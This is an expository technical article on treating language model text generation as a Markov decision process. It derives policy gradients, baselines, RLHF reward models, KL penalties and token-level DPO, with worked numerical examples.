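# Language model generation as a Markov decision process: completions, reasoning traces, tool use and images

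## Text generation as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical description of a task in which an agent makes a series of choices, each choice changes the situation the agent faces next, and some choices earn a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning methods improve the agent's rule for choosing by trying it out and making the choices that led to high reward more likely. The textbook examples are games and robots, but a language model that produces an answer piece by piece also fits the description. The methods developers use to train such models on human ratings or checked answers are based on this description.

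The idea is older than today's chat systems. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) argued that the usual ways of training text generators, which optimise the prediction of the next word, lack supervision for the sequence as a whole. Bahdanau and colleagues then treated words as the actions of a reinforcement learner, according to *Generalization in Generation* (2019). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first use at scale on large language models to 2022, when OpenAI trained its instruction-following model InstructGPT this way.

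### Tokens and next-token probabilities

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The LLaMA models have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Deciphered*), and Llama 3 has one of about 128,000. Given a sequence, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A sampling program draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the sequence, and the network runs again on the longer sequence. Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax makes the draw more predictable if the temperature is below 1 and more varied if it is above 1.

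Pre-training adjusts the network's parameters, written $\theta$, to give high probability to the token that came next in a large body of text. It doesn't measure whether a finished answer is good. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an "objective mismatch", because the network is trained to match the statistics of language, while the user wants it to do a particular task. Success at the task can often be measured, for example by a rating or by whether a program passes its tests, but the score arrives only after the last token and usually has no derivative with respect to $\theta$. Ordinary supervised training has no term for such a score, but a Markov decision process can include it as a reward.

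### The parts of the process

In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) define an MDP as a tuple $(\mathcal S, \mathcal A, P, R, \rho_0, \gamma)$: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule, a reward function, a distribution over initial states and a discount factor. For tasks with a deadline, it is convenient to add the horizon $H$, the maximum number of actions in an episode. In text generation, these terms have the following meanings.

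The state at step $t$ is the prompt $x$ and the tokens generated so far, $s_t = (x, y_0, \dots, y_{t-1})$, or $(x, y_{<t})$ for short. The action $a_t$ is the next token $y_t$, so the set of actions is the vocabulary. The transition appends this token to the state, giving $s_{t+1} = (x, y_{\le t})$. The initial state is the prompt alone, drawn from a dataset, and $\rho_0$ is the distribution of prompts in that dataset. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model, which assigns a probability to each token in each state.

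Sun and van der Schaar (2025) give a small example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. The prompt is "The color of the sky" and the limit is two new tokens. The policy picks "is", which changes the state to "The color of the sky is". It then picks "blue", and the episode ends because it has reached the limit.

Most episodes end when the sampler draws a special end-of-sequence token from the vocabulary. The process then enters an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives no reward. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) adds such a state so that responses of different lengths fit into one process. If the end token never comes, the length limit $H$ cuts the response off, and the designer has to decide what reward the fragment gets. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025)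 sends the unfinished text to the answer checker like any other response. ThinkPrune, a method that Yang and colleagues describe, gives zero reward to any response that exceeds the limit. The choice matters because the length of an episode depends on the policy. The rules of a board game determine when play stops, but a language model stops by emitting a token, so training can lengthen or shorten episodes as a side effect of whatever it rewards.

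The mechanics of text generation determine every part of the Markov decision process except the reward function. Usually, the reward is zero for every token but the last, which receives a score $R(x, y)$ for the whole response. This is called a terminal reward, and the rest of this section assumes it unless a formula uses a different one.

### Why the Markov property holds

"Markov" refers to a condition on the transitions. The distribution of the next state must depend only on the present state and action, and the earlier history must add no information:

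$$P(s_{t+1} \mid \text{all states and actions up to step } t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

For text the condition holds by construction, since the present state contains the entire history. There is nothing further back that could matter.

The last token alone is not enough to serve as the state, because what follows a word like "the" depends heavily on the text before it. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) uses the one-token version as an approximation, and adds the exact statement that a language model is a Markov chain of order $K$, where $K$ is its maximum context length. When a conversation exceeds that length and the software drops the oldest tokens, the next-token probabilities depend only on the tokens that remain. However, a reward that depends on the dropped text can no longer be determined from the visible text, which is then insufficient as the state of the decision process.

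*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that in a task with a finite horizon, the prospects at a given position may depend on how many decisions are left. A state that didn't include the time step would therefore be incomplete. The text state does include it, since counting the tokens after the prompt gives $t$.

This definition of the state is convenient, but it makes the number of states very large. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{45}$ different texts of ten tokens. A training run can visit only a tiny fraction of them, so the classical method of keeping a table with one entry per state is impractical, and learning depends on the network treating similar texts similarly. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore regard pre-training as necessary, because it provides a usable representation of the states before reinforcement learning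 begins.

Transitions in text generation are deterministic, because appending a token to a string has exactly one result. In other settings they can be random, as when a robot's wheel slips or an opponent makes an unexpected move. Once the prompt is fixed, all the randomness in the text therefore comes from sampling tokens from the policy. The score can still be random. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that human ratings are better modelled as a distribution than as a fixed number, since people disagree with one another and one person's judgement varies from day to day. Replacing the rating by its average for each response doesn't change the expected reward, so the formulas below can treat $R$ as fixed.

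### Trajectories and the objective

A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions from the prompt to the end of the episode. Its probability is a product with one factor for the initial state and two for each step:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $T \le H$ is the number of actions actually taken. In plain text every transition factor equals 1, and what remains is the probability of the prompt times the probabilities of the tokens:

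$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho_0(x) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.7 after "The color of the sky", and then gives "blue" a probability of 0.8, the two-token response "is blue" has probability $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. Long responses have tiny probabilities even when every token is likely. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about $10^{-46}$.

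The return $R(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, and the policy objective is its expectation over prompts and responses:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb E_{\tau \sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)] = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau).$$

With a terminal reward, the sum over tokens has only one non-zero term, the score of the response. Han and Hu (2026) use this in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* to show that the token-by-token objective equals the expected score of a complete response. Treating the whole response as one action therefore gives the same $J(\theta)$. When the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $J(\theta)$ is the probability that a single attempt at a random prompt succeeds.

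The expectation in $J(\theta)$ is over texts that the policy itself produces, whereas pre-training and supervised fine-tuning average over texts that somebody else wrote. Changing $\theta$ therefore changes the data as well as the probabilities the policy assigns to it, so the gradient of $J$ needs its own derivation.

### The discount factor

The general definition of the return is $R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Tasks without an end need discounting, or a similar device, so that policies that run forever can be compared. In an example from *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), an agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step forever has an infinite return if $\gamma = 1$ and a return of 10 if $\gamma = 0.9$.

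Text generation does not have this problem, and Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks set $\gamma = 1$. Shen and colleagues justify this choice by saying that the episode always terminates at the end-of-sequence token, but nothing forces a policy to emit that token. Han and Hu instead assume that generation terminates with probability one, and note that a maximum response length enforces this in practice. With a finite horizon and bounded rewards, the return is finite under any policy.

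A smaller $\gamma$ would penalise length, because the terminal reward of a response with $T$ tokens would shrink to $\gamma^{T-1} R(x,y)$. Sun and van der Schaar observe that with $\gamma = 1$ a correct answer of 300,000 tokens counts as much as one of 300. Even $\gamma = 0.99999$ would reduce the short answer's reward to 0.997 of its value and the long one's to 0.05.

One might want that, as long responses cost money. The danger is that the policy gives up accuracy for brevity. Ayoub and colleagues work out when this happens. For $\gamma$ close to 1, the discounted objective is approximately

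$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\bigl[1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr],$$

with $p$ the probability of success and $L$ the average length of a successful trajectory. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 the term with $L$ becomes so small that it can only break ties between policies of equal accuracy. Further from 1 it can do more. They construct a case in which one policy always succeeds but takes three or four steps, and a rival takes two steps but succeeds only some of the time. Put the rival's success rate at 0.8 and let the reliable policy take three or four steps equally often. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the reliable policy has the higher discounted return, 0.77 against 0.72; at $\gamma = 0.8$ the order is reversed, 0.58 against 0.64. In their own training runs on mathematics problems, discounting shortened the responses substantially while accuracy matched that of the undiscounted baseline. So $\gamma = 1$ is a convention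 with a good reason behind it, and the alternative is a usable form of length control for a designer who keeps $\gamma$ near enough to 1.

### The policy gradient

Training raises $J(\theta)$ by gradient ascent. It estimates $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, the direction in parameter space in which $J$ grows fastest, and takes a small step in that direction. The derivation below follows Shen and colleagues and allows the transitions to be random, since this requires no extra work.

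Differentiating the sum that defines $J$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau).$$

This requires that the return of a given trajectory does not depend on $\theta$, which is true for a fixed scoring rule. The formula is correct but impractical to compute, because it sums over every possible trajectory. The sum is also not an average weighted by $p_\theta(\tau)$, so we cannot estimate it in this form from a handful of sampled responses.

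The repair is an identity from elementary calculus. Because the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, it follows that

$$\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau) = p_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau).$$

Substituting this puts the missing weight back, and the sum becomes an expectation:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb E_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\bigl[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\bigr].$$

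Now take the logarithm of the trajectory probability. The product turns into a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log \rho_0(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The distribution of prompts does not depend on $\theta$, and neither do the transition probabilities, however random they may be. Their gradients are zero. Only the policy's terms survive:

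$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb E_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Bigl[R(\tau) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

To use the formula, a training program samples responses, scores them, multiplies each score by the gradient of the log-probability of the response's tokens, and averages the results. This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The program doesn't need to differentiate the score, so the score can be a human rating or the exit code of a test suite. It also doesn't need the transition probabilities. This matters little for plain text, where the transitions are known and trivial, but it is essential when a search engine or another outside system adds text to the state.

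Supervised fine-tuning on the same response would compute the same sum of log-probability gradients. The two methods differ in where the response comes from and in the factor $R(\tau)$, which only the policy gradient includes.

### Baselines, value and advantage

The estimator is right on average but noisy in any particular batch. *Generalization in Generation* attributes its "notorious variance" to sampled texts often earning little or no reward. A large constant in the rewards also adds noise, regardless of the task. Suppose a scorer gives 101 to good responses and 100 to bad ones. Each sampled response, good or bad, then contributes a large update towards making itself more likely, and the small difference between good and bad emerges only after these updates cancel over very many samples.

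Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the return removes this. It is legitimate because the log-probability gradient averages to zero in every state:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible actions sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and the expected gradient of the log-probability is therefore zero. This means that subtracting a baseline from the return does not change the expected policy gradient, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. The purpose of the baseline is to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate.

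Han and Hu state the condition for whole responses. The baseline may be random and may depend on the prompt, but given the prompt it must be independent of the response it corrects. Sampling $G$ responses to one prompt and using the average score of the other $G-1$ as the baseline for each satisfies the condition. Using the average of all $G$ breaks it, because each response's own score enters its baseline. Han and Hu show that this only multiplies the estimate by the constant factor $(G-1)/G$, or 7/8 for groups of eight, and adjusting the learning rate compensates for this.

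The same zero also justifies dropping the rewards that came before an action from its weight, since the action cannot affect them. The remaining rewards, from step $t$ onwards, are called the reward-to-go, written $G_t$. With a terminal reward, there are no earlier rewards to drop, so every token in the response carries the same weight $R(x,y) - b$.

A better baseline would depend on the state. The value function is the expected future return from a state when the policy continues from there, and the action value is the same expectation once the next action is fixed:

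$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb E_\pi[G_t \mid \text{state } s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb E_\pi[G_t \mid \text{state } s, \text{ action } a].$$

Their difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is the advantage. It is positive when the action does better than the policy's average from that state and negative when it does worse. Replacing the return by the advantage leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

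$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb E_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

In text generation, appending a token leads to exactly one next state, and the reward is zero until the last token. With $\gamma = 1$, the advantage of any token before the last is therefore $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the amount by which that token raised or lowered the expected final score. The last token's advantage is the actual score minus the value just before it. The advantages along a response sum to $R(x,y) - V(x)$, the actual score minus the score expected from the prompt, because the intermediate values cancel.

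### Two tokens worked through

In a small example, the vocabulary has two tokens, "a" and "b", and there is a single prompt. Every response has exactly two tokens, so $H = 2$ and there is no end token. The reward is 1 for "ab" and 0 for everything else. Under the policy, the first token is "a" with probability 0.6. If the first token is "a", the second is "b" with probability 0.5.

The objective is the probability of generating "ab", so $J = 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. This is also the value of the prompt. If the first token is a, the value of the new state is 0.5, the probability that the next token is b. If the first token is b, the value is 0 because the response can no longer be "ab".

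Suppose the policy has a separate logit for each token in each state. The undiscounted form of a lemma in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) then gives the derivative of $J$ with respect to a logit as the product of the probability of reaching the state, the probability of the token in that state, and the token's advantage.

| State | Next token | Probability | Expected reward after it | Advantage | Gradient on its logit |
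|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt | a | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.12 |
| prompt | b | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.12 |
| prompt, a | b | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.15 |
| prompt, a | a | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| prompt, b | either | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient favours a at the first step and b at the second. After a wrong first token, the gradient for the second step is zero because both continuations fail. One step of gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1 moves the probability of a from 0.6 to about 0.656 and the probability of b after it from 0.5 to about 0.574, which raises $J$ from 0.3 to about 0.377.

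A real training run estimates the gradient from samples instead of computing it from this table, and the choice of weight affects the variance of that estimate. For example, the true gradient for the logit of a at the first step is 0.12. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to that logit is 0.4 when the sampler draws a and −0.6 when it draws b. With the raw return as the weight, the 30% of responses that read "ab" contribute 0.4 each and the rest contribute nothing, so the average is 0.12 and the variance is 0.0336. If we subtract a baseline of 0.3 from the return, "ab" contributes 0.28, "aa" contributes −0.12, and a response that starts with b contributes 0.18, because making b less likely makes a more likely. The average is still 0.12, but the variance falls to 0.0264.

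The contribution of "aa" has the wrong sign. Its first token was right and its second was wrong, but a single score for the whole response penalizes both. Using the true advantages as weights corrects this. Drawing a then contributes 0.08 whatever follows, and drawing b contributes 0.18. The average is still 0.12, but the variance drops to 0.0024, about a fourteenth of its original value. This method requires the true values, which can be read off the four possible responses in this example. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion two-token responses, and a training program has to estimate the value of a half-written text from samples or with a second network. Han and Hu describe this estimation as often difficult in practice.

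## A single completion scored by a model of human preference

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy receives a prompt, writes one response (often called a completion) and gets one score. The score comes from a reward model rather than from a person reading the response. The reward model is a second network that developers have trained beforehand on people's comparisons of responses.

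*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version of this method. Labellers saw four responses to the same input and picked the best. The reward model started from the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning trained the policy to raise that number. Later systems usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and use the fine-tuned model as the initial policy.

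### A reward learned from comparisons

A comparison is not yet a reward. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $R(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\bigl(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

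Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training fits a network $R_\phi$ by minimising $-\log \sigma(R_\phi(x,y_w) - R_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the recorded comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the person preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred response 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred response 1 lower.

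Chaudhari and colleagues give two practical reasons for collecting comparisons instead of ratings. Ranking responses takes less effort than scoring each one exactly, and people do it more consistently. Rankings also yield more data, since a ranking of $N$ responses contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, or six for four responses.

The resulting reward is meaningful only for comparing completions of the same prompt. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, point out that adding any quantity $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt leaves every difference between those completions' rewards, and so every predicted preference, unchanged. A poem that scores 3.0 therefore isn't necessarily better than tax advice that scores 1.0. Adding $c(x)$ doesn't change which policy is best, because it shifts the policy objective by the average of $c(x)$ whatever the policy does.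 In the gradient, $c(x)$ behaves like a baseline with the wrong sign, adding noise but no bias.

The reward is also only an estimate. The comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts and responses, and Chaudhari and colleagues note that many different functions fit them perfectly but give different scores everywhere else. Training then moves the policy towards high-scoring text, which may be unlike anything the labellers saw. A program that checks a mathematical answer has other faults, but it does not rely on a reward estimated from a sample of comparisons.

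The reward applies only to whole responses, because people rarely give useful opinions on unfinished ones. The network can also score a fragment, but it was not trained on human judgements of fragments.

### One action or many

Two decision processes describe this kind of training. At the response level, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action that ends the episode, so the horizon is 1. This is a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context. At the token level, each token is an action, and the reward is zero until the response is complete.

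| | Response level | Token level |
|---|---|---|
| State | the prompt | the prompt and the tokens so far |
| Action | a whole response | the next token |
| Transition | to the end of the episode | appends the token |
| Horizon | 1 | the length limit $H$ |
| Reward | $R_\phi(x,y)$ | 0, then $R_\phi(x,y)$ at the last token |
| A critic can estimate | the value of the prompt | the value of every partial response |
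| A baseline may depend on | the prompt and other responses to it | also the tokens already written |

The response-level view is older than chat models. According to *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025), researchers in interactive machine translation already treated a full translated sentence as a single action, and their algorithms did not differ markedly from those now used for language models. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) defines the set of actions as all token sequences up to a maximum length, which for 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 means about $10^{450}$ sequences. Algorithms don't have to list them all, because the policy samples a response one token at a time whether the action is defined as a token or a whole response.

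*REBEL* (2024) explains why a completion's tokens can be merged into a single action. Transitions are deterministic, so the prompt and the list of tokens determine every intermediate state. The policy receives no outside information during generation, so it would lose nothing by choosing the entire response in advance.

As the previous section showed, the token-level and response-level formulations have the same objective when the only reward is the final score. Every token in a response then has the same weight in the policy gradient, and the response-level estimator, $(R_\phi - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, is the token-level estimator written as a single term. Both formulations still differ from supervised fine-tuning because they sample responses from the policy being trained.

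The two formulations lead to different estimators. When each token is an action, a critic can estimate the value of a partial response, and training can credit a token with the change in value it caused. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for RLHF, works this way. When the whole response is the action, a critic has no intermediate state to evaluate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, mixes the two formulations. It describes the environment as a bandit that ends the episode after one response, but trains with PPO and a value function.

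### Does the critic help?

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that training in this setting doesn't need a critic. A critic reduces variance but introduces bias when its estimates are wrong, a tradeoff that is worthwhile when gradients are very noisy. A pre-trained and fine-tuned model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, which should keep the noise moderate.

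The first test varied the PPO setting $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage estimate uses the actual final score, and lower values rely more on the critic's estimates for later positions. On a dialogue dataset with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased from 1.

They then compared complete methods on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH). GPT-4 judged each output against a reference response, and each method's score was the percentage of its outputs that won.

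| Method | Baseline | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | critic, per token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | critic, per token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | moving average of rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | average of the other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The second and third rows are the closest to a test of the formulation. The per-token critic did no better than a simple running average, and the differences are small. PPO's responses on Llama averaged 16.5 tokens, against 47.2 for REINFORCE, so that run may have gone wrong for reasons unrelated to the choice of action.

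RLOO's lead doesn't show that treating the whole response as one action is better than treating each token as an action. The method samples four responses per prompt and uses the leave-one-out baseline, which removes the arbitrary shift $c(x)$ exactly, unlike a moving average over all prompts. The same baseline is valid at the token level, but Ahmadian and colleagues note that they didn't explore this combination. The results therefore support dropping the critic for short responses scored once, with a language model as the only judge.

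### The KL penalty, token by token

Because the reward model is unreliable far from its training data, developers charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to samples from the first. With a coefficient $\beta$ for the size of the charge, the objective becomes

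$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The reward now depends on $\theta$, but the earlier derivation of the policy gradient assumed that it did not. Differentiating the new term adds $-\beta\,\mathbb E[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$ to the gradient. That expectation is zero, for the same reason that a baseline does not change the expected gradient, so training can treat the penalty as an ordinary part of the score.

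Both probabilities are products over tokens, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum, and each token can carry its own share:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} R_\phi(x,y) & \text{at the last token}\\ 0 & \text{before it.}\end{cases}$$

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses this reward. It sets $\beta = 0.05$ in most runs and 0.0325 with the larger, 70-billion-parameter reward models, which worked better with a weaker penalty.

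For example, a three-token response might have a score of 1.0, $\beta = 0.1$ and log-ratios of 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0. At the response level, the log-ratios sum to 1.3, so the penalty is 0.13 and the total is 0.87. At the token level, the rewards are −0.05, +0.02 and $-0.10 + 1.0 = 0.90$, which add up to the same total. The second token's reward is positive because the policy gave that token a lower probability than the reference did. A single token's log-ratio can be negative, but the KL divergence, which is an expectation over samples, cannot.

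Response-level and token-level updates can weight the tokens differently even though the totals are the same. A response-level update weights all three tokens by 0.87. A token-level update can leave out the penalties that came before each token, which gives weights of 0.87, 0.92 and 0.90. Both updates are correct on average because a later token cannot change an earlier penalty.

In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) state the equivalence for a discount factor of $\gamma = 1$. In the example, the equivalence fails at $\gamma = 0.9$, because discounting lowers the token-level return to $-0.05 + 0.018 + 0.729 = 0.697$ but leaves the response-level return at 0.87.

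The penalised objective has a known optimum. If the policy could take any form, the best one would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.1 in score multiplies a response's odds against a rival by 2.7, and a lead of 1.0 multiplies them by about 22,000. The penalty limits the effect of small errors in the reward model much better than that of large ones.

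### Responses that never end

Under a literal reading of the token-level definition, a response that the length limit cuts off before its end token receives no score from the reward model. Its return is only the sum of the KL penalties, which would be −0.13 in the three-token example.

A response that never stops gets no score, which amounts to a score of zero, and zero has no special meaning on a Bradley-Terry scale. If a reward model's scores for some prompt run from −3 to −1, a response that never stops does better than every finished one, and training would teach the policy to avoid finishing. Adding 5 to all the scores would reverse the incentive without changing any predicted preference.

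Scoring the fragment like a finished response avoids the arbitrary zero, but the reward model may not have seen such text in training. Brown and colleagues' pseudocode subtracts a penalty when a response reaches the limit. How large the penalty must be depends on the reward model's scale, so a value from one project needs checking before it is used in another.

### Direct preference optimisation at the token level

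Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Its original derivation is at the response level. Solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone. If $\ell_\theta(y)$ stands for the log-ratio $\log\bigl(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr)$ of a response, the loss is

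$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)]\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same loss with tokens as actions. Their starting point is a general token reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, of which the terminal score is a special case, together with the KL penalty. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the best achievable future return after action $a$ in state $s$, and $V^*(s)$ for the best achievable from $s$ before the action. The optimal values satisfy

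$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}),$$

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a\mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta},$$

with $V^* = 0$ once the response has ended. The first line is a Bellman equation: it expresses the value of an action through its immediate reward and the value of the next state. In this convention the reference half of the penalty sits in $Q^*$, and the other half, $-\beta\log\pi$, produces the logarithm of a sum. The equation is "soft" because that expression is a smoothed maximum, which approaches the largest $Q^*$ as $\beta$ goes to zero.

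For a fixed reference policy, there is a one-to-one correspondence between reward functions and optimal $Q^*$ functions. To compute $Q^*$ from a reward, one works backwards from the last tokens, whose future value is zero. To recover the reward from $Q^*$, one subtracts the other two terms of the first equation. Two different rewards cannot share a $Q^*$, because at the place nearest the end of a response where they differ, all later values would agree, so their $Q^*$ values would have to differ. This argument works because text only grows, so the states form a tree and generation never returns to an earlier state.

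It follows that the logits of any language model, even one with random weights, are the optimal $Q^*$ of some reward. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that this reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. It is more useful to ask whether training on comparisons leads to a reward that people would endorse.

To connect the map with comparisons, combine the equations into

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

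and add this up over a response. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the value after the end is zero. Therefore

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Two responses to the same prompt share the starting value $V^*(s_0)$, which equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ in the response-level derivation. This value cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving the DPO loss. This derivation requires both responses to end properly. If one stops at a length limit, the value of its last state stays in the sum, and the loss has no term for it.

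In the two-token example from the previous section, the reference policy writes "a" first with probability 0.6 and then "b" with probability 0.5, and only "ab" earns a reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal values are 0.535 for the prompt, 0.717 after a first token of "a" and 0 after a first token of "b". The optimal policy writes "ab" with probability 0.76, up from 0.30 under the reference policy.

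| Response | Token rewards | $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ per token | Sum | Sum plus $V^*(s_0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0, 1 | +0.182, +0.283 | 0.465 | 1 |
| aa | 0, 0 | +0.182, −0.717 | −0.535 | 0 |
| ba or bb | 0, 0 | −0.535, 0 | −0.535 | 0 |

The third column shows what Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. The original reward comes only at the last token, but the implicit reward reflects each mistake at the token where it occurs, which is the second token of "aa" and the first token of "ba".

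### Why shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged

The implicit reward is an instance of potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and replace the reward by

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For text with $\gamma = 1$, the added terms along a response cancel down to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If $\Phi$ is zero at every end state, this equals $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is constant for a given prompt. All responses to that prompt shift by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same, with or without a KL penalty. If $\Phi$ differed between finished responses, it would act as a second score and could change the best policy.

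In the table above, $\Phi = V^*$, so the second token of "ab", for example, has an implicit reward of $1 + 0 - 0.717 = 0.283$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ can represent every class of rewards consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, so DPO does not restrict the preferences a policy can express.

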